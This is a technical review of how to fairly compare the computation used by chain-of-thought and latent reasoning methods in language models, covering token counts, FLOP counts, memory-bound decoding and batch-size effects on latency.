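# Equating computation between chain-of-thought and latent reasoning models

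## Four ways to add computation before an answer

Chain-of-thought reasoning and latent reasoning are two ways for a language model to do extra computation before it answers a question. In explicit chain-of-thought, the model writes intermediate steps as text, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and uses that text as further input when it produces its answer. In latent reasoning, the intermediate computation stays in the model's hidden states, the vectors of numbers inside the network, instead of being written out. Papers on latent reasoning usually report how close a method comes to written reasoning in accuracy and how much faster it runs. Whether such a comparison is fair depends on whether the models are matched on tokens, arithmetic or waiting time, because models matched on one of these often differ on the others.

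The latent methods we consider are continuous thoughts, pause tokens and looped models. Each changes a different part of how an ordinary model answers a question, so we describe that process first.

### One pass through a transformer

These models are transformers, which convert each token in a sequence into a vector called its embedding. Each slot in the sequence is a position. The vectors pass through L layers, each of which takes in and outputs one vector per position, so a 100-token question produces 2,400 intermediate vectors in a 24-layer model. Inside a layer, attention mixes information from other positions into each position, and a feedforward network then transforms each position's vector separately. After the last layer, an output head converts the last position's final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks the next token from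 that distribution. One run through the layers is a forward pass. N is the number of parameters, the learned numbers in the embeddings, layers and head.

Attention in these models is causal, so each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. Adding a token to the end of the sequence therefore doesn't change any earlier vector, and the software can keep what it has already computed. For each position and layer, the KV cache stores a key, which is used to compute how strongly later positions attend to this one, and a value, which is the information they take from it. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (Li, Wang and Chen, 2026) gives the cache's size in bytes as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × positions × bytes per number, where heads are the parallel units of attention within a layer. A model with 80 layers, eight key-value heads of dimension 128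 and two bytes per number needs 320 KiB per position, or about 40 GiB for a text of 128,000 tokens.

Serving a request has two phases. In the first, prefill, the whole question is available from the start, so each layer processes all its positions in parallel. Position 100 does need information from position 99, but all it needs from position 99 at layer 5 is the output of layer 4, which is computed for all positions at the same time. In the second phase, decoding, the model generates text. Each pass must finish before the next can start, because the token it produces is the next pass's input. *Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference* (2025) states that software can process a prompt all at once or in chunks, but that dependencies between output tokens rule out parallel work across the tokens of one request. Each decoding step runs a single position through all the layers, attends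 to the entire cache and adds one key and one value per layer.

A sequential pass is a run through the model that cannot start until the previous run has finished. A 100-token passage takes one sequential pass if it is supplied as input, but 100 if the model has to write it.

### Explicit chain-of-thought

Jason Wei and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. If the model writes T tokens of reasoning, the prefill yields the first of them. Each written token then enters the sequence as a new position and needs its own pass through the whole model, all L layers. The last of these T passes yields the first token of the answer.

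Between two passes, the output head converts the final hidden state into a distribution over the vocabulary, the software samples one token, and the embedding table turns that token into a vector. The first layer of the next pass receives no information from that hidden state beyond the choice of token.

### Continuous thoughts

Coconut, which Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, removes that step. It feeds the final hidden state, after the last normalisation step, directly back in as the next input embedding, without sampling a token or looking up its embedding. This vector is called a continuous thought. One marker token opens the latent stretch and another closes it, after which the model returns to ordinary text. In *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) write a step of explicit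 reasoning as Decode(Transform(x, S)), where x is the current activation and S the stored context, and a latent step as the same Transform without the Decode.

The model makes m sequential passes for m continuous thoughts, the same number as for m written tokens, but each pass hands on a different amount of information. Zhu and colleagues put a token at about 15 bits and a hidden state of 2,560 sixteen-bit numbers at about 40,960. The ratio of roughly 2,700 overstates the difference because it leaves out the KV cache, through which later positions draw on earlier hidden states in both methods. But the cache carries information only from a layer at one position to higher layers at later positions, so the methods still differ in how much information they can send from the top layer back to the bottom.

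In their experiments on grade-school mathematics, Hao and colleagues used six thoughts, two for each of three reasoning steps. They considered using a classifier to decide when to stop thinking, but chose a constant number because it worked about as well. Easy and hard questions therefore get the same m, whereas a written chain varies in length with the question. Training with m thoughts also takes m + 1 passes per example, because each thought is the output of the pass before it. A written chain takes only one pass, because all its tokens are already in the training data and can be processed in parallel.

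CODI (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) feeds back hidden states as Coconut does, but first passes each one through a small two-layer network and a normalisation. It uses six thoughts between two markers, for eight positions in total. Its main novelty is in training, where one model acts as both teacher and student. The model learns to write out the reasoning as teacher and produces continuous thoughts as student. A loss term pulls the student's hidden activations towards the teacher's at the token just before the answer. Coconut's training instead replaces written steps with thoughts stage by stage. The two methods arrange their computation almost identically at inference, so they differ mainly in how they are trained.

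### Pause tokens

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) introduced a simpler method in *Think Before You Speak*. They append P copies of a learned pause token, which has no content, to the question. They ignore the model's outputs until the last copy, then start reading the answer. For a question of K tokens, this gives the model K + P vectors to work with in each layer instead of K.

All the copies of the pause token are known before the computation starts, so the model processes them with the question during prefill, and they add no sequential pass. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, describe such padding as a chain of thought in which every token is blank. This restriction makes the parallelism possible. The copies start with identical embeddings, but their representations diverge because each copy has a different position and attends to a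 different set of preceding tokens. A pause token can use an earlier one's output from a given layer only in the next layer up. Its final output is never fed back into the first layer, as a written token or a continuous thought is.

The method adds only one new embedding, which has 1,024 parameters in a model of one billion. The model needs training with pauses, since adding filler periods to a model that never had such training brought no gain. During pretraining, Goyal and colleagues inserted pauses at random positions, equal in number to 10% of the 2,048-token sequence length. They used 10 or 50 pauses when fine-tuning for particular tasks. The training loss skips positions where the next token is a pause, so the model never has to predict one.

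### Looped models

A looped model leaves the sequence as it is and sends each position through some of the layers several times. The idea goes back at least to the Universal Transformer of Dehghani and colleagues in 2019. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a large example with 3.5 billion parameters in three parts. A prelude of two layers turns the tokens into hidden states e. A core of four layers then runs R times. It starts from a random state s₀ and at each turn computes

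sᵢ = core(e, sᵢ₋₁),

so that the embedded question enters afresh on every loop. A coda of two layers converts the last state into a prediction. The model stores eight layers and applies 2 + 4R + 2 of them, which makes 132 at R = 32. With R = 1 it is an ordinary eight-layer stack.

The model uses the roughly 1.5 billion parameters in its core R times for each position. It uses another 1.5 billion in the prelude and head, and half a billion in the embeddings, only once. N is therefore a poor guide to how much a looped model computes. During training, Geiping and colleagues drew the number of loops at random for each batch, with a mean of 32, so that a user could later choose R freely.

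Each loop is a full forward pass through the shared block (*LoopCoder-v2*, 2026) and has to wait for the previous loop to finish. Looping also takes more memory. A standard cache keeps separate keys and values for every layer on every loop, so the cache for the looped block becomes R times as large even though the sequence is no longer. Geiping and colleagues list cache sharing among the savings their architecture allows.

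The other methods add their extra computation once, between the question and the answer. A looped model repeats its core at every position, including those in the question and answer, so its extra computation grows with the length of the answer, regardless of any reasoning beforehand. It can also write a chain of thought, in which case each of the T passes contains R loops.

### Loops over a padded block

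Padding widens the computation and looping deepens it, and Merrill and Sabharwal study transformers that do both. LOTUS, from Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, turns the combination into a working method. It places P latent positions between question and answer, in the main experiments six blocks of 25, or 150 positions. The model processes the question once and caches it. It then runs over the latent positions alone, all together, and repeats. On each repetition the input at a latent position is its learned embedding plus the final hidden state that the same position reached last time:

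h⁽ᵗ⁾ = f(E + h⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾ | cached question), for t = 1, …, R.

Here f is the entire base model, E is the learned embeddings, and h is the hidden states at the latent positions. The top layer's output is fed back to the bottom much as in Coconut, but for 150 positions at once, and each output returns to the same position instead of the next. During training, each latent position learns to predict one token of a written solution. At inference, these predictions are not read out, and the model decodes the answer from the latent states.

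Fan and colleagues describe the budget as R = 6 sequential steps, but their recurrence also needs a first pass to produce h⁽⁰⁾, so the full count is R + 1, or seven. Other recent methods have the same structure with different numbers. For example, FLaRe, from *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos, 2026), starts with eight latent slots of random noise and refines them together over 20 steps.

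### Positions and passes

The table shows how much computation each method adds, up to the first answer token, compared with a model that answers immediately. It leaves out the marker tokens.

| Method | What it repeats | Positions added | Sequential passes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain-of-thought | the whole model, for each written token | T | T |
| Continuous thoughts | the whole model, for each latent vector | m | m |
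| Pause tokens | nothing; more positions share one pass | P | 0 |
| Looped model | the looped block, at every position | 0 | R − 1, through the block only |
| Looped padded model | the whole model, over the latent positions | P | R + 1 (R in the paper's own count) |

Existing classifications group the methods differently from these columns. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) puts pause tokens and Coconut in a single row, as latent token generation whose context grows with the number of tokens. Both do add positions, but the shared row hides that pause tokens add no sequential passes while Coconut adds m. Ouali and colleagues come closer to the columns here. They separate horizontal methods, which feed back one slot at a time, from vertical ones, which loop or work within the hidden states, and parallel ones, which refine all slots together. Zhu and colleagues use "horizontal" differently,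 for a memory state that a model carries along the sequence.

If one of these methods scores higher than another, its form of reasoning may be better, or it may have used more computation. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their pause model has a "computational advantage" over the standard model at fine-tuning and inference. Hao and colleagues equalized computation in one sense by giving a pause-token baseline as many pauses as Coconut has thoughts. With six of each, the two models have the same number of positions, almost the same number of parameters, and nearly equal arithmetic at inference, because every extra position goes through the layers once in either model. But Coconut makes six more sequential passes, which increases both its serial depth (the longest chain of operations that must wait for one another) and the time a user waits. It also takes seven passes per training example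 where the baseline takes one, and it learns from written reasoning steps that the baseline never sees. A higher score for Coconut could come from the information in its vectors, the longer chain of computation, or the richer training, and matching the number of positions doesn't separate these explanations.

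## Counting tokens: what an equal number of reasoning steps does and does not equate

The most common way to compare reasoning methods is to count the tokens they use before the answer. In token-count matching, two models get the same number of intermediate tokens, and each continuous thought counts as one. More often, papers leave the counts unequal, report them beside accuracy, and call a method more efficient if it scores about as well with fewer tokens. In step-count matching, a variant, one latent vector stands for one step of a written solution, however many tokens that step takes.

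Papers differ on what a step is. *MUX* (2026) trains each latent vector to match a piece of the written solution, which can be one calculation in a mathematical task or one sentence in prose. SIM-CoT, as *Interpreting Latent CoT Reasoning as Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes it, uses an extra decoder during training to tie each latent vector to its written step. Hao and colleagues set only a ratio of c thoughts per written step, and their training objective doesn't encourage a thought to encode the step it replaces. The ratio is also approximate, because their model for grade-school mathematics always uses six thoughts, which gives three thoughts per step on a two-step problem and one on a six-step problem.

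### The case for counting tokens

*LiveK12Bench* (2026), which tests models on school examinations, explicitly defends token counts. Each generated token takes one forward pass and is billed as one unit, so the count tracks both computation and price. Each token also takes up space in the model's context and KV cache. The count includes "thinking" tokens that the provider hides from the user. Models split text into tokens differently, but this changed the length of identical prompts by less than 9%, while token counts differed about fivefold between reasoning strategies.

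Token counts are also easy to obtain, even for closed models, because providers report them. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Kaiser, Frigessi and colleagues (2026) use them to measure correct answers per 1,000 generated tokens. On CogniLoad, a benchmark of logical puzzles, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro had nearly the same accuracy (0.76 and 0.75) but generated 6,232 and 14,416 tokens on average. Someone paying for those tokens can use that comparison without knowing either model's architecture. But Kaiser and colleagues warn that generated tokens "are not total compute", since they don't measure arithmetic, latency or energy.

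The defence assumes that each token requires one pass through the model and that every pass takes the same amount of computation. This is reasonable for ordinary text models of similar size, but false for some latent methods.

### The cost of one token under each method

A position-pass is one position going once through the model's layers. A written token and a continuous thought each add one position-pass, which can't start until the previous one finishes. The continuous thought takes slightly less computation because the model doesn't need to compute a distribution over the vocabulary, though CODI's small extra network adds some of that computation back. Ten thoughts and ten written tokens in the same model therefore require about the same arithmetic, latency and cache, so a token count is a fair basis for comparing them.

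A pause token also adds one position-pass but no sequential pass, so equal numbers of pauses and thoughts differ in waiting time. Prices reflect a similar difference between reading and writing. *LatentRAG* (2026), which describes a search system that reasons in latent vectors, says OpenAI charges about six times as much for an output token as for an input token, although both go through the layers once.

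The number of tokens can also differ from the number of sequential passes when the output is ordinary text. The system in *LatentRAG* can translate its latent vectors into readable thoughts and search queries, and it then outputs about as many tokens as Search-R1, which writes its reasoning out. It still needs far fewer sequential passes because, once the latent vectors exist, the thoughts and queries don't depend on one another and the model can decode them in parallel.

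A model that loops R times can use up to R times as much computation per token as the same model without loops. In the model that Geiping and colleagues built, a token at R = 32 needs 16.5 times as many layer applications as at R = 1 (132 against eight). The factor stays below 32 because the opening and closing layers run only once. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025) describes how the model can stop looping at a given token once successive loops produce nearly the same prediction. Two tokens from the same looped model can therefore take different amounts of computation. If a looped model and an ordinary one both answer in 50 tokens, we can't tell from the token count how much more arithmetic the looped model did.

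### Coconut's original table

Hao and colleagues published the best-known comparison of this kind in 2024. They trained GPT-2 separately on three datasets. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems, while ProntoQA and ProsQA ask for logical deductions about invented categories. ProsQA, which they designed, has more lines of deduction that don't lead to the answer. Their latent reasoning method, Coconut, used two thoughts per step on GSM8K and one on the logic tasks, for a total of six per problem on each dataset.

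| Method | GSM8K accuracy | Tokens | ProntoQA accuracy | Tokens | ProsQA accuracy | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit chain-of-thought | 42.9% | 25.0 | 98.8% | 92.5 | 77.5% | 49.4 |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 8.2 | 99.8% | 9.0 | 97.0% | 14.2 |
| Pause tokens | 16.4% | 2.2 | 77.7% | 3.0 | 75.9% | 8.2 |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 2.2 | 93.8% | 3.0 | 76.7% | 8.2 |

The token columns include the answer, which is why a model that doesn't reason uses 2.2 tokens on GSM8K. Coconut's count is exactly six higher than that model's on every dataset, so it includes the thoughts but not the two marker tokens around them. The pause-token model also processes six extra positions, but its count is the same as for answering directly. The columns are therefore close to a count of sequential passes, and they omit the computation done on the pause tokens.

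In the comparison between Coconut and written reasoning, using fewer tokens means less computation after the question, because both methods run the same GPT-2 once per token or thought. Hao and colleagues also timed both methods on one A100 processor, one question at a time. On GSM8K, written reasoning took 0.26 seconds per question and Coconut took 0.09, close to the three-to-one ratio in tokens.

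Coconut uses fewer tokens than chain-of-thought on all three datasets, but its relative accuracy varies. On GSM8K, it uses a third of the tokens and scores 8.8 percentage points lower. On ProntoQA, it uses a tenth of the tokens, and both methods score close to 100%. On ProsQA, it uses fewer tokens and scores 19.5 points higher. The ProsQA result doesn't establish that the latent thoughts did the reasoning, because *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) reports that Coconut can solve ProsQA without any reasoning tokens.

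The token ratio also overstates the saving on the whole request, because the table leaves out the question's tokens. If a ProsQA question takes 200 tokens, the model needs about 249 position-passes with written reasoning and 214 with Coconut, a saving of 14% rather than the 71% calculated from the table's token counts. The table also omits the extra passes that Coconut needs during training.

The results are also specific to GPT-2, a small, old model. Hao and colleagues tried Coconut on GSM8K with Llama 3.2-3B and Llama 3-8B, using one thought per step, and it beat answering directly by 5.7 and 1.4 points. With GPT-2 and two thoughts per step, the gain was 17.6 points.

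### A later claim of efficiency from token counts

More recent papers still measure efficiency by token counts. *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Latent-SFT, in which each latent token is a weighted mixture of the embeddings of all the words in the vocabulary. During training, an encoder compresses each run of r written tokens into one latent token. With r = 2 and Llama 3.2 1B, Latent-SFT averages 55.8% accuracy on four arithmetic datasets with 10.3 latent tokens, while written reasoning averages 53.8% with 56.5 tokens. Deng and colleagues describe this as a roughly 5.5-fold reduction in reasoning length. They also divide accuracy by length, which gives 5.41 for Latent-SFT and 0.95 for written reasoning.

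The count leaves out some of the work behind each latent token. To form the mixture, the model weights and adds up every embedding in the vocabulary, whereas for a written token it looks up just one. Llama 3.2 1B has about 128,000 embeddings of 2,048 numbers each, so the mixing adds roughly half a billion arithmetic operations to the 2.5 billion of an ordinary pass. A latent token therefore takes about a fifth more computation than a written one, which is too little to cancel a fivefold saving. The count also leaves out the training of the encoder, which has the same structure as the language model.

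Dividing accuracy by length can also favor short reasoning over correct reasoning. CoLaR-5, another latent method in the same comparison, gets only 41.7% of the questions right, but it uses 4.57 tokens, so its ratio is 9.12, well above Latent-SFT's 5.41. The ratio is undefined for a model that answers without any reasoning tokens.

The number of latent tokens can also be misleading if the model goes on to reason in text. *Dynamic K-Head* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the model uses one continuous thought and then writes 28 tokens, including three calculations. The latent count is one, but the paper reports 31 tokens because it also includes the text and two markers. Counted this way, CODI with six thoughts averages 15.21 tokens on GSM8K. Deng and colleagues list CODI at 6.00 with the same base model because they count only the latent tokens. Figures from the two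 papers therefore can't go into the same chart without conversion.

Li and colleagues claim that their method, which chooses the number of thoughts for each question, uses 20.9% fewer tokens than CODI. Their count is more complete than most, but it leaves out the processing of the question. The model finishes its thoughts at different times for different questions in a batch, so the software regroups the questions before decoding the answers. From their description, the software seems to run each question through the model a second time at that point, which would add arithmetic without adding to the token count.

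### Wordy reference chains

A ratio of written to latent tokens also depends on how the written solutions are phrased. In the GSM8K training data that Hao and colleagues used, a solution consists only of equations, such as 4−2=2 followed by 2/.5=4. Explaining the same steps in full sentences could take several times as many tokens. In *Reasoning Beyond Language*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) argue in favour of latent reasoning that words such as "so" and "the" lengthen a chain but contribute little to the reasoning. But if the saving comes from dropping those words, a terser written chain could achieve part of it too. Li and colleagues trained on both kinds of solution, and written reasoning used 2.82 times as many tokens as their method with equations and 4.31 times as many with sentences.

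The same effect may explain part of the result for Latent-SFT. If each latent token replaces two written ones, the chain should be about half as long, but Deng and colleagues report a reduction of 5.5 times. On GSM8K the method uses 12.8 latent tokens, which would correspond to about 26 written tokens, while the baseline writes 70.1. Plausibly, the latent tokens come from equation-only solutions, while the baseline writes full sentences. In that case, the change in wording would shorten the chain by a factor of about 2.7, and the latent representation would shorten it by a further factor of two.

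### Information capacity

Equal token counts also don't equate how much information each step can pass on. If a vocabulary has |V| entries, a written token can distinguish at most |V| possibilities, so it carries at most log₂|V| bits. For GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 entries, that is 15.6 bits. *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) compares this with a latent vector that has d usable coordinates, each of which can take B distinguishable values. The vector can carry d × log₂B bits, and it has the larger capacity whenever

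d × log₂B > log₂|V|.

GPT-2's hidden states have 768 coordinates. Even if the model could use only one bit of each, a continuous thought could carry as much information as 49 written tokens, so it is at least possible for one latent vector to stand for a whole written step. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Masked Bit Modeling* (2026), which makes a similar comparison for image models, assigns a nominal 16 bits to each coordinate but notes that the effective information may be lower.

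A continuous thought can hold more information than a written token, but the model uses about the same number of arithmetic operations to produce either one. If a calculation needs ten operations in a row and one pass can do only five, a wider vector doesn't let the pass do the other five.

Evidence also suggests that models don't use their capacity well. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) reports that disturbing Coconut's continuous thoughts has little effect on its behaviour, while written reasoning is highly sensitive to similar disturbances. Deng and colleagues found that average accuracy was 55.8% when they restricted latent tokens to mixtures of word embeddings, but 47.7% when they used raw hidden states, which can take values outside that range. In their experiments, keeping the vectors interpretable to the model mattered more than giving them the greatest possible freedom.

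The KV cache also lets a written chain store more than its tokens alone. In a reply to Arike, the commenter nostalgebraist points out that this cache grows with the length of the chain, while the state that a looped model refines has a fixed size. If a task requires an operation over many intermediate results, a written chain can keep adding results and look them up later, but a fixed state will eventually run out of room. Nostalgebraist calls the argument "hand-wavey", and it applies mainly to loops at a single position, because continuous thoughts add cache entries just as written tokens do.

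## Counting arithmetic operations, and why they do not fix the waiting time

Token counts are misleading when some tokens take more computation than others, so some papers match models on FLOPs instead. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers. In a FLOP-matched comparison, both methods are allowed the same number of FLOPs per question. Anyone who knows a model's dimensions can work out the count on paper.

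### Operations in one pass

Most of a layer's arithmetic is multiplying vectors by matrices of parameters. For each position, each parameter requires one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOPs. If the layers contain N parameters, processing one position therefore takes about 2N FLOPs.

Attention adds work that involves no parameters. Suppose the context holds S tokens and each hidden vector has d numbers. For every token in the context, a layer computes the dot product of a query and a key, which takes about 2d FLOPs, and then adds in a weighted value, which takes another 2d. Over L layers, that comes to 4LSd. Finally, the output head compares the last hidden state with each of the V entries in the vocabulary, at a cost of 2dV. The total for one position is

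F = 2N + 4LSd + 2dV.

*How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) gives figures that let us check the formula. Its ordinary 20-layer model has d = 2,176 and 1.136 billion parameters in its layers. With a context of 4,096 tokens, these parameters account for 2.27 billion FLOPs per token, attention for 0.71 billion and the output head for 0.14 billion, which matches the paper's total of 3.13 billion up to rounding. With 16,384 tokens, attention alone takes 2.85 billion FLOPs, more than half of the total of 5.26 billion. In a standard layer, attention takes more FLOPs than the parameters once S exceeds 6d, or about 13,000 tokens for this model. Below a few hundred tokens, 2N is a good approximation.

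Papers don't all count operations the same way. In their appendix, Goyal and colleagues count only multiplications, so their figures are half of those from the formula above.

### The total for each method

Let the question have K tokens and the answer A tokens. A model that answers directly puts K + A positions through its layers, at a cost of 2N(K + A). Written tokens, thoughts and pauses all add positions at 2N each, while loops make every position more expensive. If N_once is the number of parameters that the model uses once and N_rec the number in the repeated block, Schwethelm and colleagues give the cost per position as

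2(N_once + R·N_rec).

As an example, an invented model has 3 billion parameters in its layers and answers a 100-token question in ten tokens. Each position requires 6 billion FLOPs, so answering directly takes 660 billion. The looped version runs 1 billion of its parameters once and the other 2 billion four times.

| Method | FLOPs added | Setting in the example | Added in the example (billions) |
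|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts | 2N·m | m = 6 | 36 |
| Explicit chain-of-thought | 2N·T | T = 24 | 144 |
| Pause tokens | 2N·P | P = 24 | 144 |
| Looped model | 2(R − 1)·N_rec·(K + A) | R = 4 | 1,320 |

The six thoughts add the least arithmetic. The written chain and the pauses each add four times as much, and the looped model adds about nine times as much as either of those. Its three extra loops apply to all 110 positions, so they add as much arithmetic as 220 written tokens, compared with 24 in the written chain.

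### What the totals often leave out

The looped model's position in this ranking depends on whether the count includes processing the question, which accounts for 1,200 billion of its 1,320 billion extra FLOPs. Counting only the work done after the question leaves 120 billion, fewer than the written chain adds. That count is reasonable when a server already has the question in its cache from an earlier request, as it might with a long document that many users ask about. For a new question, it leaves out most of the looped model's extra computation.

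The formulas also assume a KV cache. Without one, the model would reprocess the whole sequence for every new token, and writing the 24 tokens in the example would require processing 2,700 positions, counting repeats, instead of 24.

Thoughts and pauses can skip the output head, which removes a larger share of the arithmetic in small models with large vocabularies. In Llama 3.2 1B, the head accounts for about a fifth of the arithmetic in a pass. Extra modules add arithmetic. The looped models that Schwethelm and colleagues trained have a small layer that feeds the question back in before each loop, which adds 1.7% to the arithmetic in a pass with two loops and 6.7% with eight.

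Loops also repeat attention and enlarge the KV cache. Schwethelm and colleagues calculate these effects for their model when it loops over 16 of its 20 layers and its number of parameters stays fixed. At a context of about 4,000 tokens, going from one loop to eight raises the computation per token from 3.13 to 20 billion FLOPs. The cache for one sequence grows from 0.71 to 4.71 GB, so an accelerator with 80 GB of memory can serve 16 sequences at once instead of 105, a reduction that a FLOP count doesn't measure.

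### The case for matching FLOPs

A FLOP count doesn't depend on the chip or the software, so other researchers can reproduce it years later. It also includes work that token counts miss, such as pauses and loops. The main argument for it is that it lets researchers compare a latent method with other uses of the same computation. In a reply to Arike, nostalgebraist accepts that latent recurrence has benefits and asks "when, if ever, do you want to spend the marginal unit of compute" on it. Someone with enough compute to run a model with continuous thoughts could instead run a larger ordinary model, or let the ordinary model write more tokens. Showing that a latent method beats the model it started from doesn't answer this question, because the latent method used more computation. Nostalgebraist found little evidence either way in the papers available in early 2025.

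In the example, we could instead use each method's extra FLOPs to run a larger ordinary model that answers directly. That model would have about 3.16 billion parameters for the six thoughts, about 3.65 billion for the written chain, and 9 billion for the looped model. Matching a 9-billion-parameter model is hard, and an evaluation that compares only 3-billion-parameter models doesn't test whether the looped model can do it.

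Goyal and colleagues make a similar calculation for pause tokens. P pauses pass through L layers, while k extra layers would apply to all K positions of the question, so the pauses take less computation if P·L is less than k·K. In a 24-layer model with a 100-token question, ten pauses take as much computation as 2.4 extra layers. They also calculate that ten pauses match three extra attention heads per layer, which would add only 48 million parameters to their model of one billion. They argue that such a small expansion couldn't account for the gains they saw from pauses. This is plausible, but the argument rests on parameter counts, and training the larger model would be a stronger test.

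Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, ran an experiment of this kind on looped models. They used a short fine-tuning to teach Qwen3.5 models of 0.8, 4 and 9 billion parameters to run some of their layers twice, which raised the computation per token by about 25%. They trained an unlooped version of each model on the same data and tested it with token limits from half to twice the usual one. They compared each looped model with the unlooped version's best result at the same or lower total FLOPs. They cut off both models' reasoning shortly before the token limit to leave room for an answer.

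On two mathematics benchmarks, the looped 0.8-billion-parameter model averaged 57.3% and the unlooped one 54.8%. At 4 billion parameters, the looped model scored 87.7% and the unlooped one 88.2%, and at 9 billion both scored 90.2%. So the loop was the better use of additional FLOPs only in the smallest model. The rule for ending the reasoning, which requires no extra computation, raised the unlooped 0.8-billion model from 44% to 54%, a larger gain than the loop gave. If only one of the two models had used the rule, the comparison would have measured the effect of the rule instead of the loop. These loops had little training, so the result may not carry over to models that learn to loop during large-scale pretraining.

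### Why equal arithmetic can take unequal time

FLOP matching counts every operation equally. That can be roughly right for energy or hardware budgets, but it often fails for waiting time, because a chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them.

The chapter *All About Transformer Inference* in *How To Scale Your Model* gives figures for Google's TPU v5e, an accelerator chip. The chip can perform 197 trillion FLOPs per second but read only 0.82 trillion bytes per second from its main memory. In the usual sixteen-bit format, each parameter takes two bytes, so our 3-billion-parameter model occupies 6 GB. To produce one token, the chip must read all 6 GB, which takes 7.3 milliseconds. The 6 billion FLOPs for that token take only 0.03 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are idle for most of the pass. *LIMINAL* (2025), which models decoding on various chip designs, likewise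 finds that the designs use 1% or less of their tensor arithmetic capacity at low batch sizes.

Engineers describe this balance by arithmetic intensity, the number of FLOPs a computation performs per byte it reads. When a chip multiplies M vectors by the same matrix, it reads the matrix once and uses it M times. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) derives an intensity of M FLOPs per byte for sixteen-bit parameters. The TPU v5e can do 240 FLOPs in the time it takes to read one byte. A pass shared by fewer than about 240 positions is therefore memory-bound, meaning that reading memory sets its speed. With more positions, the pass becomes compute-bound, because arithmetic then takes longer than reading memory.

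The 240 positions can come from one request or from many. The model processes all of a question's positions at once, so a long question can keep the chip busy by itself. During decoding, the model processes only one position per request in each pass, so the server must batch requests together to keep the chip busy.

Pauses and written tokens can therefore take the same arithmetic but different amounts of time. With a single user, 24 pauses raise the first pass from 100 positions to 124. The chip reads the same 6 GB either way, so the pauses add almost no time. Writing 24 tokens takes 24 more passes, and the chip reads the 6 GB again in each one.

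The chip must also read the block's parameters again on each loop, because 4 GB is far too much to hold in its fast local memory. Looping therefore saves storage but not memory traffic. Our looped model reads 18 GB per pass, as much as an ordinary model of 9 billion parameters.

### How batch size changes the ranking

The next table gives the estimated waiting time that each method adds on one such chip when 1, 32 or 240 identical requests arrive together. The time for each pass is the longer of its reading time and its arithmetic time. The estimates exclude attention, the cache and all software delays.

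| Method | FLOPs added per request (billions) | 1 request | 32 requests | 240 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous thoughts (6) | 36 | 44 ms | 44 ms | 44 ms |
| Explicit chain-of-thought (24) | 144 | 176 ms | 176 ms | 176 ms |
| Pause tokens (24) | 144 | about 0 | 23 ms | 175 ms |
| Looped model (4 loops) | 1,320 | 161 ms | 341 ms | 1,608 ms |

For one user, the looped model does nine times as much extra arithmetic as the written chain and still finishes slightly sooner. With 32 users, it takes about twice as long as the chain, because the 3,200 question positions already keep the arithmetic units busy, so each loop over them takes as long as its arithmetic requires. Under these assumptions, the looped model is no longer faster once there are five simultaneous requests.

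Pauses and thoughts also change places. Six thoughts take six memory-bound passes at any batch size up to 240, while the time for the pauses grows with the number of requests. If the questions alone already fill the chip, P pauses and m thoughts take equal time at a batch size of

B = 240 × m / P.

With six thoughts and 24 pauses, this gives 60 requests. The pauses are faster up to that number, after which the thoughts are faster. At 240 requests, the 24 pauses take as long as 24 written tokens, so the FLOP count is then a good guide to the difference in time between the pauses and the thoughts.

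The figure of 240 applies only to one chip and one number format. *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) estimates that decoding with ordinary models stops being memory-bound at batch sizes of only 25 to 49 on Nvidia's H100, though it describes the estimate as a diagnostic, not a predictor. If the threshold were 30, pauses would lose their advantage over thoughts at about eight requests.

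Batching helps less with long contexts, because requests share the parameters but each has its own KV cache. A larger batch means more caches to read, so attention during decoding stays memory-bound at any batch size. How To Scale Your Model calculates the effect for Llama 2 13B with contexts of 8,192 tokens on eight chips. Going from one request to 240 would raise total output only from 201 to 964 tokens per second, while the time for each pass would grow from 5 to 249 milliseconds. With caches one-fifth the size, the batch of 240 would produce 4,529 tokens per second. These are theoretical limits, and the larger batches wouldn't fit in the memory of those eight chips.

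This affects looped models more because their caches are larger. *WaveFront Decoding* (2026) calculates that, without cache sharing, a repeated layer in the models it studies is memory-bound at every batch size once the context reaches about 200 tokens. A large batch therefore makes arithmetic the limit for short contexts like the one in our example, but not necessarily for long ones.

### Measured speeds

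Measurements confirm that extra arithmetic adds little waiting time only while the chip has unused arithmetic capacity. *Late Entry in Looped Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of decoding with a model that loops four times. One processes a single row of numbers per request in each call to the model, and the other processes 81 rows to produce several tokens in parallel. The parallel method was 3.90 times as fast as the single-row method with one request, but only 0.77 times as fast with 32 requests. A smaller parallel version, with 25 rows per request, was still 1.34 times as fast as the single-row method with 32 requests.

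*Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) timed complete passes with the chip already full, processing 32 sequences of 128 tokens, or 4,096 positions, together. Doubling the number of loops from three to six roughly doubled the time, and so did doubling it again to twelve, as a FLOP count would predict.

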